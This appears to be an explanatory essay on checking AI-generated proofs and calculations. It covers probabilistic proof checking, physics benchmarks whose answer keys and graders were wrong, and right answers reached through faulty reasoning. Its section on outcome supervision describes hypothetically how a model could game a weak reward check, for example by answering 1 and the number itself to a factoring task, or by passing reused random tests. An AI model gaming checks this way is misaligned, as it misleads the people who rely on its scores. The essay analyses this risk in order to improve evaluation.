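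Suppose a proof is correct if it satisfies 1,000 conditions, and exactly one fails. Checking one condition at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the failure. Suppose we could instead select each condition by a coin toss and ask whether an odd number of the selected conditions fail. The answer would be yes whenever the selection included the failed condition, which happens half the time. The chance of a yes would still be exactly half if 2 or 700 conditions failed, for much the same reason as in Freivalds's test.

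Answering that question directly would require checking about 500 conditions. The rewritten proof saves the checker this work by including entries for combinations of conditions. The author might falsify an entry, so the checker also tests whether the entries are consistent with each other. For example, the entries for two separate combinations determine what the entry for both together should be. Listing every combination of 1,000 conditions would take more space than the universe has, and much of the difficulty in proving the theorem was getting the same effect with a text of manageable length.

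None of this justifies sampling the steps of an ordinary proof. Without the rewriting that spreads the effect of every flaw across the text, a flaw stays in one place, and a small random sample will probably miss it, as we saw with obfuscated arguments. We also can't apply the parity test to a paper, because its sentences aren't numbers that can be added.

The theorem requires a formal proof, which a proof assistant can usually check in full. The rewritten proof is therefore most useful when the checker has very little computing power. It is no better than the original for checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

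### When the answer key is wrong

The tests described so far work on questions that nobody has answered before. Most measurements of AI models instead compare the model's answers with a key of known answers, so they depend on the key being right.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. The answers were meant to be hard to guess, and where the natural answer was a formula, the models usually had to evaluate it for particular numbers. With web search, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording.

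Chandra and colleagues had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, and the score at one stage was nearly 90% (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). When the physicists re-examined the disputed answers, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these errors, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right.

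This should happen more often as models improve. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, the key is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, but they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on about 12% of questions, and in about five out of six of those, the model will be right and the key wrong. If the model were right only half the time, it would be right and the key wrong in only about one disagreement in ten.

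Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists investigate 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases the fault was in the benchmark, such as a wrong solution or a missing assumption. In another 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 were real model errors. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. One question about an energy didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

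The corrections raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the CritPt benchmark from 32.3% to 87.5%, although the second figure covers fewer questions, some of which the physicists had repaired.

For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a good way to find correct answers that the grader rejected, but it won't find wrong answers that the grader accepted. A wrong answer can match a wrong key if both contain the same mistake. This is unlikely when two people work out a long decimal separately. But some of the physicists who contributed problems to TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to solve them, so a model's answer and the key could come from the same misunderstanding.

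### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. A model that extends the doubling pattern will correctly answer 16 for five points, but the same reasoning gives 32 for six points, when the correct answer is 31.

Graders who look only at the answer can't tell this guess from a proof. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, 11% to 20% of the solutions with right answers contained mistakes. Arkoudas and Batzoglou quote another study in which models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning. If, for example, 80% of those answers were right, at least one in five of the right answers would have come with faulty reasoning.

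The gap depends on the model, so these older rates may be much too high for current models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that it shrinks for the best and largest models, which they think rely less on superficial patterns. They also quote earlier work in which models fell far short of solving Olympiad problems and often reached their occasional right answers through shortcuts. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, but experts still judged nearly half of the research proofs in Sun's test to be flawed, and an answer key would have been little help in finding them.

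Grading answers alone can also distort comparisons between models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares models' proofs on qualities such as simplicity as well as correctness. In one test, it counted every solution with a correct final answer, even if the solution didn't justify that answer. The unjustified solutions made one model, Gemini 3 Flash, look better than the justified ones did. A proof that leaves out the difficult part can easily be shorter and simpler than a good one.

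Whether faulty reasoning matters depends on what we want from the answer. If Claude had found the factors of RSA-896 through a misunderstanding of number theory, the factors would still be correct. But a teacher who wants to know the number of regions for seven points should care how the model got 16 for five points.

### Questions without a quick test

Many mathematical claims can be settled by a quick check only if they are false. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, equals zero only at points on a certain line. One zero anywhere else would refute it. Computers have found enormous numbers of zeros on the line, but no finite number of them could prove the hypothesis. When a mathematician and Claude proved it in November 2026, they had no number to publish as a certificate. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that a machine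 checked about 17 million lines of proof code instead.

Neither kind of check can settle some claims in physics. A formal proof can show that a theory is consistent, but not that it describes the world. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) makes this point about quantum gravity. AI can produce self-consistent theories of quantum gravity, but nobody can test them because observing the relevant effects would take machines far beyond current technology. A physicist might get 49 out of 50 calculations right with a model's help and still be unable to tell whether the theory behind them is true.

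Forecasts can eventually be checked, but usually too late for the person who has to act on them. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a forecast. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Advice is even harder to check, because a patient who follows a model's advice and recovers doesn't find out what would have happened with the other treatment.

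When there is no test for a particular answer, people often rely on the model's record. This is reasonable, but a record gives much weaker assurance than a certificate. Even if we treat TheoPhysEval as a random sample of similar problems, 49 right answers out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. At 98% per calculation, an argument that needs 50 independent calculations would have only a 36% chance of getting them all right. Mistakes can also spread. GLM 5.3, one of the weaker models in the test, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

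Checking that an answer is correct also doesn't verify other claims about it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found solutions already in the literature. Checking that the solutions were correct would not have shown whether they were new.

### Rewarding answers in training

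Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer passes a check, so the model can learn to exploit any weakness in that check. Suppose we reward a model for giving two whole numbers whose product is RSA-896. It can get the reward every time by answering 1 and RSA-896. We would add a rule against that, but the gaps in a more complicated check may be much harder to anticipate.

Random tests have a similar weakness if a trainer reuses them. If the trainer used the same twenty lists of coin tosses in every round, a model could get full marks by producing matrices that pass those twenty trials. Tossing the coins again after each answer would prevent this. An answer key can't be protected in the same way, because the answer marked correct for a given question is always the same.

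Ansari and colleagues warn that training models to score well on flawed benchmarks can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalize correct reasoning. In their audit of six benchmarks, physicists examined 74 PRISM-Physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They attributed none of the failures to the model, so training on those grades would have penalized it for mistakes it hadn't made.

The effect on the model would depend on the type of fault. If a grader accepts only one way of writing a formula, the model may learn to write it that way, which is harmless. In the energy question with two possible conventions, the model might learn to guess which one the question's author meant when it should point out that the question is ambiguous. If an answer key repeatedly contains the same physics mistake, the model is rewarded for making it too. Random mistakes in a key do less damage because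 they don't teach the model anything consistent.

Even with a perfect answer key, a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that can prove it. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on answers alone could also make later step-by-step approval less reliable.

### Cost and coverage

The table compares the cost of checking a result by each method.

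| Method | Cost of a check | What it can cover | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-wise approval | About 50 hours for 1,000 steps, at three minutes each | Any argument that people can follow | Flaws the reader missed, and anything missing from the text |
| Formal verification | Often minutes or hours of computer time, plus expert time to read the statement and definitions | Claims that somebody can state and prove formally | Whether the statement means what people think it does |
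| Checking the answer | Often under a second | Questions with a certificate, a random test or a known answer | The reasoning, and any other answer from the same source |

These figures leave out the work of producing something to check, which can be far greater.

Different parts of an argument can be checked by different methods. A proof might use 400 of its 1,000 steps to find a solution to an equation, even though the later steps rely only on the fact that the solution works. The author could replace those 400 steps with the solution itself, and the reader could check it by substituting it into the equation. At the flaw and miss rates given earlier, this would raise the chance that the whole argument is sound after one reader approves it from 5% to about 16%. A reader or a proof assistant would still have to check the other 600 steps.
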